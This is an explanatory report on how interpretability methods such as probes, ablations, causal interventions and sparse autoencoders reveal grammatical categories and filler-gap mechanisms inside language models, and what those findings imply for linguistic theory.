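# What linguistics and cognitive science have learned from concepts discovered in language models

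## What counts as learning about people from inside a language model?

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) reports a pattern in the numbers that language models compute when they process "I know who the man liked", where "who" is the object of "liked" even though it comes at the start of its clause. Using the same pattern to alter the models' processing of "It was clear that the man liked" made them more likely to predict a full stop, as though this sentence also had its object already.

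Results like this come from interpretability, the study of what a model's internal states represent and how they produce its output. A language model is a neural network, a large system of adjustable numerical connections, that engineers train to predict the next word or word-piece in a text. No one gives it a list of nouns or a rule of agreement, yet researchers who examine trained models keep finding states that correspond to categories of grammar and meaning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count Jeffrey Elman among the forerunners of this work. In 1991, he analysed the internal states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word.

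Researchers disagree about whether such findings teach us anything about people. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that the mechanisms inside models are good hypotheses about mechanisms in the brain. They reject the view that neural networks matter to linguistics about as much as submarine engineering matters to the study of fish. A hypothesis is not yet a finding about people, though, and how much more evidence it needs varies considerably from case to case.

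### What outputs alone can show

Training starts with a model whose predictions are no better than chance. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure compares this prediction with the word that really follows, then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the error would be smaller if the same context came round again. Repeated over vast amounts of text, that is the whole lesson. (Strictly, the units are word-pieces: Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".)

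Because a language model outputs probabilities, researchers can test its grammar without looking inside it. They usually measure surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and less likely words have higher surprisal.

Experimenters test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which differ in a single respect, because the probability of a whole sentence also depends on how common its words are. Futrell and Mahowald point out that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, but gives the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵, because its words are rarer. In a minimal pair, a model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The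 keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun is singular. In data that Futrell and Mahowald reproduce, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in every case with a plural subject and in 79% of cases with a singular one; people producing verbs for such sentences get 85% right. When other experimenters replaced the content words with random ones, leaving the sentences grammatical but meaningless, the accuracy of an older type of network fell only slightly.

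Such tests establish what a model does, but not how it does it. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical outputs may compute them in entirely different ways, one by a general rule and the other by a shortcut that happens to work on the test. A claim that a model contains a concept therefore needs evidence from its internals.

### Activations and directions

A modern language model processes text in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for each word, computes an update based partly on the lists for earlier words, and adds the update to that word's list. The list for one word at one layer is called an activation. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea.

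Suppose some layer gives the activation (1, 2) after "The author near the senators" and (5, 0) after "The authors near the senators". A direction, which is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies, may carry meaning even if the individual numbers don't. For example, the direction a = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. We find how far an activation lies along it by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. This gives 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 for the singular phrase and 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3.0 for the plural one. If singular subjects generally came out near 2.2 and plural ones near 3.0, the direction would track grammatical number.

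Researchers look for directions because single units of a network are often hard to interpret. One unit might respond both to plural nouns and to comments in computer code. A common explanation is that models store more properties than they have numbers to store them in, by giving the properties directions that overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis. Not every property lies along a straight line, but the idea that properties correspond to directions holds well enough in many cases to be useful, and most of the methods below rely on it.

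### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. For example, they collect activations for many sentences, label each one "singular" or "plural", train the probe to separate the two, and test it on new sentences. In the toy example, a probe could classify everything above 2.6 along the direction as plural. Success shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but not whether the model uses it. Millière cites experiments in which erasing a property that probes could read well had no major effect on the model's predictions. A probe also detects only the properties that researchers have labelled. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that methods with a fixed set of concepts may miss anything novel in a model.

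Ablation directly tests whether a model uses a particular unit, group of units or direction, by switching it off and seeing what the model can no longer do. Removing the direction a from the activation (1, 2) means subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (−0.32, 0.24). This lies at zero along a, and the plural activation would too after the same treatment, so the direction no longer separates the two sentences. Researchers did something similar to BERT, a Google model that predicts blanked-out words instead of next ones, by erasing information about grammatical number at different layers. Millière reports that the drop in the model's accuracy on agreement closely matched the loss of that information. Such a result shows that the model depends on the ablated part for the task, but not what the part computes. When ablation has no effect, another part may have taken over the work.

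In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation during a run and observe how the output changes. The version that matters most for the linguistic cases changes one direction only. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, apply it to pairs such as the two sentences about authors and senators. The sentence that the model is processing is the base, with activation b, and the sentence that supplies the new value is the source, with activation s. The new activation is

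b + (s·a − b·a)a

where a is a direction of length 1 and the dot stands for the multiply-and-add operation used above. Here b = (1, 2) and s = (5, 0), so b·a = 2.2 and s·a = 3.0. The difference is 0.8. Adding 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64) to the base gives (1.48, 2.64).

Both numbers in the activation are different now, but the change affects only the chosen property. The new activation's value along a is 1.48 × 0.6 + 2.64 × 0.8 = 3.0, the same as in the plural sentence. Its value along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), which stands for everything else in this small space, is still −0.4, as it was in the base. Copying the whole source activation would have changed that second value to 4.0, and nobody could then tell which of the two changes had altered the output.

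If the direction really controls agreement, the model should now continue the singular sentence with "are". Arora and colleagues score the effect by the logarithm of an odds ratio:

log [ (p(is) ÷ p(are) before) × (p(are) ÷ p(is) after) ]

Suppose "is" has a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1 before the intervention, and "is" has 0.2 and "are" 0.4 afterwards. The ratio of "is" to "are" before the intervention is 6, and the ratio of "are" to "is" afterwards is 2. The score is the natural logarithm of their product, 12, which is about 2.5. An intervention that leaves the probabilities unchanged scores zero.

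The formula requires a direction, which researchers can find in several ways. They can reuse the weights of a probe, subtract the average singular activation from the average plural one, or freeze the model and search for the direction that best produces the desired change in output. This last method is called distributed alignment search, and Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald used it for their displaced objects. It yields much stronger effects. In a model with a billion parameters, Arora and colleagues measured an average score of 10.74 for the search, 3.66 for probes and 0.03 for random directions. But a search that powerful can also impose mappings that the model never learned. After they adjusted for this, probes scored 4.24 and the search scored 3.34.

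A successful intervention is good evidence that a direction can control a behaviour, but it doesn't show how general that control is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey for linguists, says an effect should hold across different vocabulary, sentence frames and distracting words before researchers credit the model with a grammatical abstraction.

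The supervised methods all begin with a property that the researcher has in mind. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a second network that splits activations into features without the researcher specifying any of them in advance. An encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the products to rebuild the activation. In the standard version, training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the sum of the feature strengths.

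Another example with two numbers shows why the penalty matters. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the available features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild the activation with strengths 3 and 4, which sum to 7. The third can rebuild it alone with strength 5, so the penalty favours using only that feature. The method can separate properties that a model has packed together because it can have more features than the activation has numbers, as with the three features and two numbers here.

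The result is a set of directions without names. A person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label, such as "legal clauses". A coherent set of passages shows that the feature follows some recurring pattern in text. It doesn't show whether the label describes that pattern correctly or whether the model relies on the feature. Testing the model's reliance on a feature requires an ablation or another intervention. Millière describes one combination of these methods, in which researchers traced subject-verb agreement in a very small model to fewer than 100 connected parts. Some parts detected whether the main subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of an intervening phrase, and the model carried the subject's number across the phrase to where the verb would come.

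### From a mechanism to a claim about people

Even a perfect result of this sort would still be about a model. Futrell and Mahowald imagine one involving c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree structure that many grammatical theories rely on. (In "Mary's brother admires himself", the phrase "Mary's brother" c-commands "himself" but the word "Mary" does not, which is one account of why "himself" has to refer to the brother.) In their example, a single unit in a model is positive whenever one word c-commands another and negative otherwise. They admit that no real finding is ever this clean.

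Researchers who found a unit representing c-command in a language model would conclude that the relation is useful for predicting English, because the model formed it while learning to do so, and that a learner can acquire it with little built-in knowledge specific to language. They would also have a worked example of how a network of simple units could represent such a relation, which is relevant because the brain is also such a network. They would not have shown that people represent it that way. They would learn even less from failing to find the unit, because the method might have missed it, the model might manage without something that people need, or neither people nor models might need c-command.

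### Four grades

The word "discovery" covers all the cases in this field, though they differ in how much anyone learned from them. The scale below is original to this report, and its examples are illustrations, not findings.

| Grade | What it takes | An example of such a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Researchers find in a model a category that they already had | A direction in the model separates singular from plural |
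| Evidence in an existing dispute | The finding makes one side of a standing disagreement more or less credible | A network with no built-in grammar forms a relation that one side held to be unlearnable without it |
| Tested prediction | Researchers draw a hypothesis from a model's internals and then check it on people | The model's mechanism should fail on a certain kind of sentence, and readers turn out to stumble there too |
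| New concept | Experts lacked the concept and can learn to use it | A distinction between sentences that no grammar had drawn, and that linguists can apply once they have seen it |

Recovery is the easiest grade to reach, partly because probes need labels, and even an unlabelled feature needs a person to recognise what its examples have in common. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes this point about the whole family of techniques, drawing on an earlier analysis by the philosopher Tim Räz. Recovery still has value, since it shows that a category linguists defined by hand also emerges in a model trained only to predict text.

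*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) applied the one-direction intervention across fifteen languages and four models. A direction that controlled a construction in one language often controlled it in others, and the effect was stronger between languages with similar grammars. The paper presents this as a source of hypotheses about multilingual speakers that "could potentially be tested in humans". The result will not reach the third grade, a tested prediction, until someone runs those tests. The earlier finding that two units track grammatical number in an older network did reach it, because the researchers who studied those units went on to run experiments with people.

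To be graded as new, a concept must be one that people learn to use, because experts have learned nothing from a concept they can't grasp. This standard is stricter than the field's own usage. Barez and colleagues define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not people can describe it, and by that definition models may hold many concepts that nobody has noticed. The concept does not have to be about people; the example Barez and colleagues give of knowledge recovered from a model comes from chess.

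## Do language models rediscover the categories linguists already use?

Most researchers studying grammar inside language models have looked for structures that linguists described long ago. One such structure is the parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "Dogs near water bark", "water" links to "near", "near" links to "dogs", and the subject "dogs" links to the verb "bark". "Water" and "bark" are next to each other in the sentence but three steps apart in the tree, while "dogs", the word the verb agrees with, is only one step from "bark".

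### Parse trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the activations for a sentence contain its whole parse tree. Their idea was that the distance between two activations might match the number of steps between the two words. If h_i and h_j are the activations for two words, the structural probe computes

(B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j))

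Here B is a matrix, a grid of numbers that converts one list of numbers into another. The formula subtracts one activation from the other, applies B, squares each number in the result and adds up the squares. Training adjusts only B, not the language model, to bring this squared distance as close as possible to the number of tree steps between the two words. The same B has to work for every pair of words in a collection of parsed newspaper sentences.

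Suppose that activations have four numbers, and that the fourth carries something unrelated to syntax. A suitable B would keep the first three and drop the fourth:

| Word | Activation | After applying B |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0, 0, 4) | (1, 0, 0) |
| near | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| water | (1, 1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) |
| bark | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |

For "water" and "bark", the difference after applying B is (1, 1, 1), so the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. For "dogs" and "bark", it is 1. Both match the distances in the tree, as do those for the other four pairs. Without B, the fourth number would have raised these two squared distances to 12 and 2.

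Squared distances can represent branching that ordinary distances can't. If three words all depend on a fourth, each is one step from it and two steps from the other two. With ordinary distances, two of the three could lie on opposite sides of the fourth, but no position would fit the third. With squared distances, all three fit, each in a direction perpendicular to the others. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked better in practice.

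To turn the distances back into a tree, they joined all the words by the shortest possible set of links and counted how many of these links were also in the linguists' tree. Some links are easy to get right. In "Dogs near water bark", a rule that links every word to the next one gets two out of three. The scores on newspaper text were:

| What produced the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| A rule that links each word to the next | 48.9% |
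| Probe on ELMo's word vectors, before it takes context into account | 26.8% |
| Probe on averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% |
| Probe on those vectors after a layer with random, untrained connections | 59.8% |
| Probe on ELMo, an early language model, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| Probe on BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The random layer is the most informative comparison, because it has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but has learned nothing from text. Its 59.8% measures how well the probe can do with the words and their order. The other 17 to 23 points came from the models' training. A second probe read each word's depth in the tree from the length of its activation. It identified the sentence's topmost word 90% of the time in BERT-large, against 64% for the best baseline. The tree also took up only a small part of the activations, which had 1,024 dimensions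 in the largest models. Accuracy stopped improving once B kept 64 to 128 dimensions.

This result is purely recovery, since the probe had to be trained on the linguists' trees to find them in the models. A later section discusses whether a score of this kind could be partly an artefact of the probe. The experiment also didn't test whether the models use these distances when they predict words.

### Subjects, tenses and plurals across languages

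Subjects are more abstract than the parse tree of a single sentence, because what counts as a subject depends on the whole language. In English, the pronoun in "she laughed" has the same form as the one in "she chased him", so English groups the person who laughs with the person who chases. In Basque, the noun for the one who laughs takes the same form as the noun for the one being chased, and the noun for the chaser has a special ending, called the ergative. Hindi and Urdu follow this pattern in part of their grammar.

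Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Subjecthood*, looked for this difference in multilingual BERT, a version of BERT that Google trained on many languages. For each of 24 languages, they took 1,012 nouns that were subjects of a verb with an object and 1,012 that were objects. They trained small classifiers that used the model's activations to tell the subjects from the objects. In the best layers, accuracy passed 90% for most languages.

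The classifiers were then tested on nouns of a kind absent from their training data, the subjects of verbs with no object, such as "the lawyer" in "The lawyer laughed". In most languages, the classifiers labelled the great majority of these nouns as subjects. The classifiers for Basque, Hindi and Urdu labelled more of them as objects, though less consistently than Basque grammar would require.

Word endings alone could explain that result. A Basque classifier might have learned only that nouns with the ergative ending are subjects, and the noun for the lawyer who laughs has no such ending. So Papadimitriou and colleagues also applied each classifier, unchanged, to the other languages. The classifiers still distinguished subjects from objects with an average accuracy of 82.61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Those trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu were still more likely than the rest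 to class the laughing lawyer as an object, even in languages whose endings they had never encountered. The activation for a single noun therefore seems to reflect how its whole language organises subjects and objects. However, the sample included only one ergative language and two partly ergative ones, and classifiers trained on Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, showed the same tendency.

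The same classifiers bear on a disagreement about whether "subject" is a sharp category. Many functional linguists, who explain grammar by how people use it, think a noun can be more or less of a subject, depending on whether it performs the action and whether the sentence is about it. The classifiers' decisions fit this view. They were less decisive on the subjects of passive sentences such as "The lawyer was chased by a cat", and they were more likely to class a noun as a subject if it referred to something alive, even when its grammatical role was the same. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the model encodes subjects in a graded way. This inference is weaker than the one from transfer between languages, because if subjects in ordinary text tend to refer to living things, a classifier will use that tendency whether or not the model also has a strict grammatical category.

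Neither of these studies intervened in a model, but Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) did so with sparse autoencoders in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They studied two eight-billion-parameter models: Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical category, such as plural number or past tense, they trained a probe and estimated how much each autoencoder feature contributed to the probe's decision. They then compared the 32 most influential features across languages.

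Up to half of these features were the same from language to language. One was among the most influential features for gender in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. When the researchers switched off every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the probes on Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as much, to 64%.

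That ablation tested only the probes. To test the model itself, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one feature for each category, forced it to an unusually high or low value during translation, and checked whether the output switched from present to past, singular to plural or masculine to feminine. Changing a single feature was often enough to cause the switch, and other categories rarely changed along with it. For some categories, though, it often failed. The forced values also needed tuning for each language, and extreme ones sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

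A feature that changes the tense of translations in several languages is better evidence that a model uses tense than a probe score is. It also suggests that a model trained on overwhelmingly English text can form general grammatical categories, although Brinkmann and colleagues expect these to be biased towards the way English handles them. The researchers used labelled sentences to decide which of the autoencoder's features to examine, so the result is still a recovery of categories linguists already use.

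### Grammatical or merely probable

Recovery can also bear on an old argument against learning grammar from statistics. In 1957, Noam Chomsky, the founder of generative linguistics, compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he argued that any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds, whereas English speakers can tell that the first is grammatical and the second isn't. Futrell and Mahowald trace generative linguistics back to this argument.

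Modern models do much better than Chomsky expected, but the probability they assign to a sentence still depends on more than its grammar, including how plausible its content is. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, yet people often make this mistake, so a good model of real text shouldn't assign it a very low probability. Critics conclude that language models don't distinguish grammaticality from likelihood. The linguist Roni Katzir wrote in 2023 that this distinction is "entirely foreign" to them.

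Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in models' activations instead of their outputs. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. A linear probe learned to separate the originals from the damaged copies in six models with one to nine billion parameters. The researchers then tested it on sentences that linguists had built or judged, which contain much subtler errors, such as "The cats licked itself".

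On the largest English test set, the models' own probabilities ranked a randomly chosen grammatical sentence above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one 58% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. The probe did so 71% to 79% of the time. When the two sentences formed a minimal pair, the gap was smaller, with probabilities correct 75% to 80% of the time and the probe 80% to 88%. Probabilities did better than the probe on some constructions, such as those that leave out a repeated phrase.

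A comparison with plausibility supports the view that the probe detects grammar. In pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", both sentences are grammatical but the first is more plausible. Probability beat the probe on these pairs, although the probe had done better on grammaticality. The probe's scores were also only weakly to moderately correlated with probability across sentences (0.09 to 0.47). Though trained only on English, the probe usually did better than probability on grammaticality in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese as well, sometimes by only a point or two.

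Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested a similar claim with stricter controls in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so it has little capacity to learn the distinction itself. In one experiment they built the probe from sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. In others they built it from a single type of error, and it usually worked on other types too. The signal appeared at the word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical, not at the word before it.

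To separate grammar from probability, Li and Kim built some probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability should have failed on new sentences, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. They also subtracted from the probe's direction whatever it shared with directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties, and the probe still worked almost as well.

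Most of these probes do no more than reliably beat chance. Even in the five models with the strongest signals, average accuracy on English was 66.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. On minimal pairs, the probe did up to 13 points worse than the model's own probabilities in small models and up to 7 points better in large ones. The English direction transferred well to other languages in Llama models but much less well in two others. Li and Kim point out that training text may include discussions of grammar, such as language lessons and linguistics papers, so the models may have had some explicit instruction.

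Li and Kim consider it settled that language models can represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The two studies do make it hard to argue that models lack this distinction, so they are evidence in an existing dispute as well as examples of models rediscovering a category linguists already use. But the signal is faint in many models and absent for some constructions, and neither study altered the signal during a run to test whether the models' predictions depend on it.

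### What recovery says about people

None of these experiments involved human participants, and Wang and colleagues strongly advise against using theirs to draw conclusions about how people process language. But the experiments do provide a counterexample to the view that a learner must be born with categories such as "subject".

This counterexample is limited because the six models that Wang and colleagues studied were trained on between 2 and 15 trillion word-pieces, far more language than a child hears. Their success shows that text contains evidence for these categories, but a child might still need innate help to find it in a few years of conversation. A network without built-in grammar still has built-in preferences. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to 25 commentaries on their article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that the models succeed because their design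 favours some patterns over others. They think people may have innate preferences too, but that these could be softer and less specific to language than many generative linguists have assumed. Studies of which languages such models find hard to learn, including artificial "impossible" ones, are a separate line of evidence.

Recovering these categories also shows that continuous geometry can represent grammatical structure. Linguists usually describe syntax with discrete symbols and rules, and many cognitive scientists doubted that networks of simple units could represent anything equivalent. The structural probe gives one concrete way to do so, in which squared distances represent steps in a syntax tree. Lecture slides by Futrell (2026) list this kind of demonstration among the main uses of language models for linguistics, because it shows what is possible in a system that isn't limited to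 linguists' existing formal descriptions. Similar categories are only weak evidence that the brain uses a similar mechanism, though. People who speak these languages wrote the training text, so any system that predicts it well will benefit from keeping track of subjects, plurals and tenses, whatever mechanism it uses.

McCoy, who works on both neural networks and linguistic theory, argues in the commentary *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) that language models and generative theories are more compatible than they appear, because the models may be implementing formal structures like those generative linguists propose. An earlier paper, *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics* (2024), made the stronger claim that language models reinforce the basic tenets of generative linguistics.

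Futrell and Mahowald agree with McCoy that a learner with few built-in assumptions could converge on the structures that linguists had proposed, which they write would be "a striking victory for generativism". But they think this hypothesis still needs testing, whereas the models' success already supports a rival tradition, which holds that people learn language from the patterns in which words occur. Today's models descend directly from the networks that tradition was building in the 1980s, so a researcher from it at that time could feel vindicated by them. A generative linguist could say the same only if engineers had built today's models by scaling up parsers based on generative grammar.

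That argument is about which tradition deserves credit, and it doesn't settle what the models have learned. The categories recovered from the models don't decide between the traditions. Multilingual BERT's graded representation of subjects fits the usage-based view, while a grammaticality signal that persists in implausible sentences is closer to Chomsky's. The structural probe is neutral by design. It measures distances between words but not which of two linked words governs the other, so it avoids several points on which theories of syntax disagree.

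Li and Kim suggest two tests that would be more decisive, but leave them to future work. In generative theories, a sentence is typically ungrammatical because the grammar can't assign it a structure. If a model works this way, its activations for ungrammatical sentences should lack the usual traces of a parse tree, and interfering with those traces in a grammatical sentence should make the model treat it as ungrammatical.

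## Have model internals suggested changes to linguistic theory?

Finding a known category in a model doesn't change linguistic theory, but Boguraev and colleagues claimed in their 2025 study of displaced phrases that model internals reveal neglected factors that "could motivate changes to standard linguistic theory". Their main result, that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share a mechanism, agrees with what most theories of syntax already held. Some of their other results fit the standard account less well, especially an effect of whether the displaced phrase refers to something alive. Nobody appears to have tested for this effect in people.

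### One dependency in many constructions

The verb "liked" needs an object, so "I liked" sounds unfinished. In "The bagel, I liked", the object is "the bagel", which comes at the front of the sentence instead of after the verb. Linguists call the displaced phrase the filler and the empty position after the verb the gap. The link between them, called a filler-gap dependency, also occurs in questions such as "I wonder what the lion ate" and in clefts such as "It was the gazelle that the lion ate".

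These sentences look different and serve different purposes, but one general rule could cover them all. In *Beyond input*, Morgan and Ferreira (2021) sketch such a rule for relative clauses, like "that I fed" in "the dog that I fed". Under their rule, a clause can modify a noun but must leave that noun out. They point out that most formal theories of syntax contain a general device like this. In Chomsky's theories, the phrase moves to a new position and leaves a gap where it was. Theories that stay closer to the surface form of sentences hold instead that speakers store each pattern separately. Many researchers take this second view if they think children learn grammar by generalising from the examples they hear.

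The two views lead to different expectations about a model's internals. If a model had learned each pattern separately, we would have no particular reason to expect it to represent the gap in a cleft the same way as the gap in a question.

### Carrying a gap from one construction to another

Boguraev and colleagues wrote templates for seven constructions. Each template generates minimal pairs in which one sentence has a filler and the other doesn't, so the two should continue differently:

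| Construction | With a filler | Next | Without a filler | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | full stop | I know that the man liked | him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | full stop | I wonder if the man liked | him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | question mark | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
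| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | full stop | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | full stop | Actually, the man liked | the boy |

They also wrote versions with inanimate objects ("I know what the man built") and versions in which the dependency spans two clauses ("I know who the nurse said that the man liked").

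Boguraev and colleagues studied three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, whose training data is openly available. For each layer and each word position from the filler onwards, they searched for the single direction that best switched the model's prediction from one continuation to the other. They trained each direction on 200 sentences and their 200 partners, taken either from one construction or from all the constructions except one. They then applied each direction, unchanged, to constructions absent from its training.

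Two controls guarded against trivial explanations. One was subject-verb agreement ("The boy that the man liked is", "The boys that the man liked are"), which links words across a similar distance but involves a different kind of dependency. The other contrasted verbs that need no object, such as "ran", with verbs that do, such as "liked". The same continuations follow these verbs, a full stop or "him", but the sentences contain no filler. A direction that only encoded "a full stop comes next" would work on this control too.

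The score is again the logarithm of an odds ratio, which rises as the intervention shifts the model towards the other sentence's continuation. Boguraev and colleagues used the score from the best-scoring layer at each word position. To compare constructions, they divided a direction's score on one construction by its score on new sentences of the kind used to train it. If a direction learned from questions scored 4.6 on new questions and 3.7 on clefts, its transfer to clefts would be 3.7 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.8.

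### What transferred, and what theory expected

In single-clause sentences, transfer between filler-gap constructions was significantly higher than transfer to either control at every word position. In two-clause sentences, it was higher at nearly every position. All three models gave similar results. The models had no built-in rule for gaps, but they had formed something general enough to work across constructions. Formal theories of syntax predicted this sharing, so the result supports one side of an existing dispute.

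The effect of animacy was less expected. Changing a filler from animate to inanimate turns "who" into "what", but linguists don't usually suppose that it alters the structure of the sentence. The regression that Boguraev and colleagues fitted for the 1.4-billion-parameter model implies these average scores, before any division:

| Training sentences for the direction | Score at the filler | Score at the verb |
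|---|---|---|
| Include the tested construction, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Include the tested construction, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Other constructions only, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Other constructions only, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

A direction trained only on other constructions worked better than one whose training data included the right construction with the wrong animacy. At the verb, where scores are highest, including the right construction made no significant difference in the smallest and largest models, while matching animacy raised the score by more than four points.

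Transfer was also lopsided. Some constructions mainly supplied directions that worked on other constructions, while others mainly received them. Boguraev and colleagues suspected that frequency was the reason, so they counted the constructions in 16,622 sentences from the web. They found 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 direct questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalizations. Rarer constructions tended to receive more transfer, and common ones had a weak tendency to give more. On their account, common constructions appear often enough in training for a model to develop robust ways of processing them, which it then reuses for similar but rarer constructions.

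Topicalization and relative clauses did not fit the pattern. Topicalization is rare but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most common construction but gave little. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how these constructions differ from the others, since topicalization has a whole phrase as its filler instead of a word like "who", and relative clauses sit inside a noun phrase. Their regressions do show more transfer between constructions that share such features. But the role of frequency is still a conjecture, because there are only six frequency counts and the two exceptions were explained after the fact.

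If a grammar handled every clause with the same reusable parts, directions learned from single-clause sentences should also work in both clauses of a longer one. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", they worked as far as "nurse", dropped off at "said" and recovered gradually, with a clear effect again at "liked". This may be because nothing up to "nurse" shows that a second clause is coming, while "said" is a type of verb that was absent from the single-clause sentences. The directions may also have captured something narrower than "there is a filler", since the gap in a short sentence comes immediately after the verb, whereas after "said" it is still several words away.

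Research on human speech had already produced a related idea. In a 2022 abstract listed in ScienceGate's *structural priming*, the psycholinguist Shota Momma describes a model of how speakers plan sentences like "Who did the breeder believe that the dog bit?" In that model, speakers combine "believe" and "that" differently when a filler-gap dependency crosses the clause boundary.

How surprising these results are depends on the theory. A formal grammar specifies which sentences are possible, but it need not predict how strongly two constructions share a mechanism in a particular learner. Theories in which people learn grammar from examples already give a role to frequency and particular words, so lopsided transfer fits them well. The broad sharing across constructions is harder to explain under these theories.

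### Less training text and smaller components

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, asked whether a model could form the shared mechanism from as much language as a child receives. Their model was a small network whose training text, about 100 million words of conversation, children's television subtitles, simplified encyclopedia articles and similar material, approximates what an English speaker has heard by the age of 12. They studied direct questions, which are common in speech to children, and topicalization, which is almost absent from it. After 100 million word-pieces of training, the average scores were:

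| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The model therefore shared something between the two constructions, though directions worked best on the construction they came from. The effects appeared slowly, with scores of about 0.8 after a million word-pieces and about 3 after 10 million, passing 8 only after around 50 million. Ten million word-pieces corresponds to what children have heard at roughly ages two to five. Children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months and have robust knowledge of them between the ages of three and five.

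Desai and Nair conclude that people need learning biases specific to language. The delay is a good reason to doubt that this model learns as children do, but it doesn't identify what the model lacks. As they acknowledge, children also learn from what they see and from dealing with other people, while the model had only text. Their four conditions had no equivalent of the agreement control, so some of each score could reflect the flexibility of the search for directions.

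Their results also conflict with the frequency account. Directions learned from topicalization transferred to questions better than the reverse, by an average of 0.57 points, although questions are far more common. With further training, the two kinds of transfer became similar.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for the model components that process syntax. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Working with pairs of sentences, they replaced a component's whole output for one sentence with its output for the other, rather than learning a direction. This method, called activation patching, needs no training, so it can't overfit to a set of example sentences.

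In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the same three attention heads, two in one middle layer and one slightly later, stood out across the seven filler-gap constructions and in 20 sentences taken from real text. The other Pythia and Gemma models tested, with up to 12 billion parameters, also had a mechanism shared across the constructions.

Kumon and Yanaka ran the same analysis on "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question ("No student has ever complained"). They found no common mechanism across eight such contexts. This makes the filler-gap result more informative, because the method evidently doesn't find a shared mechanism for every set of constructions that linguists group together.

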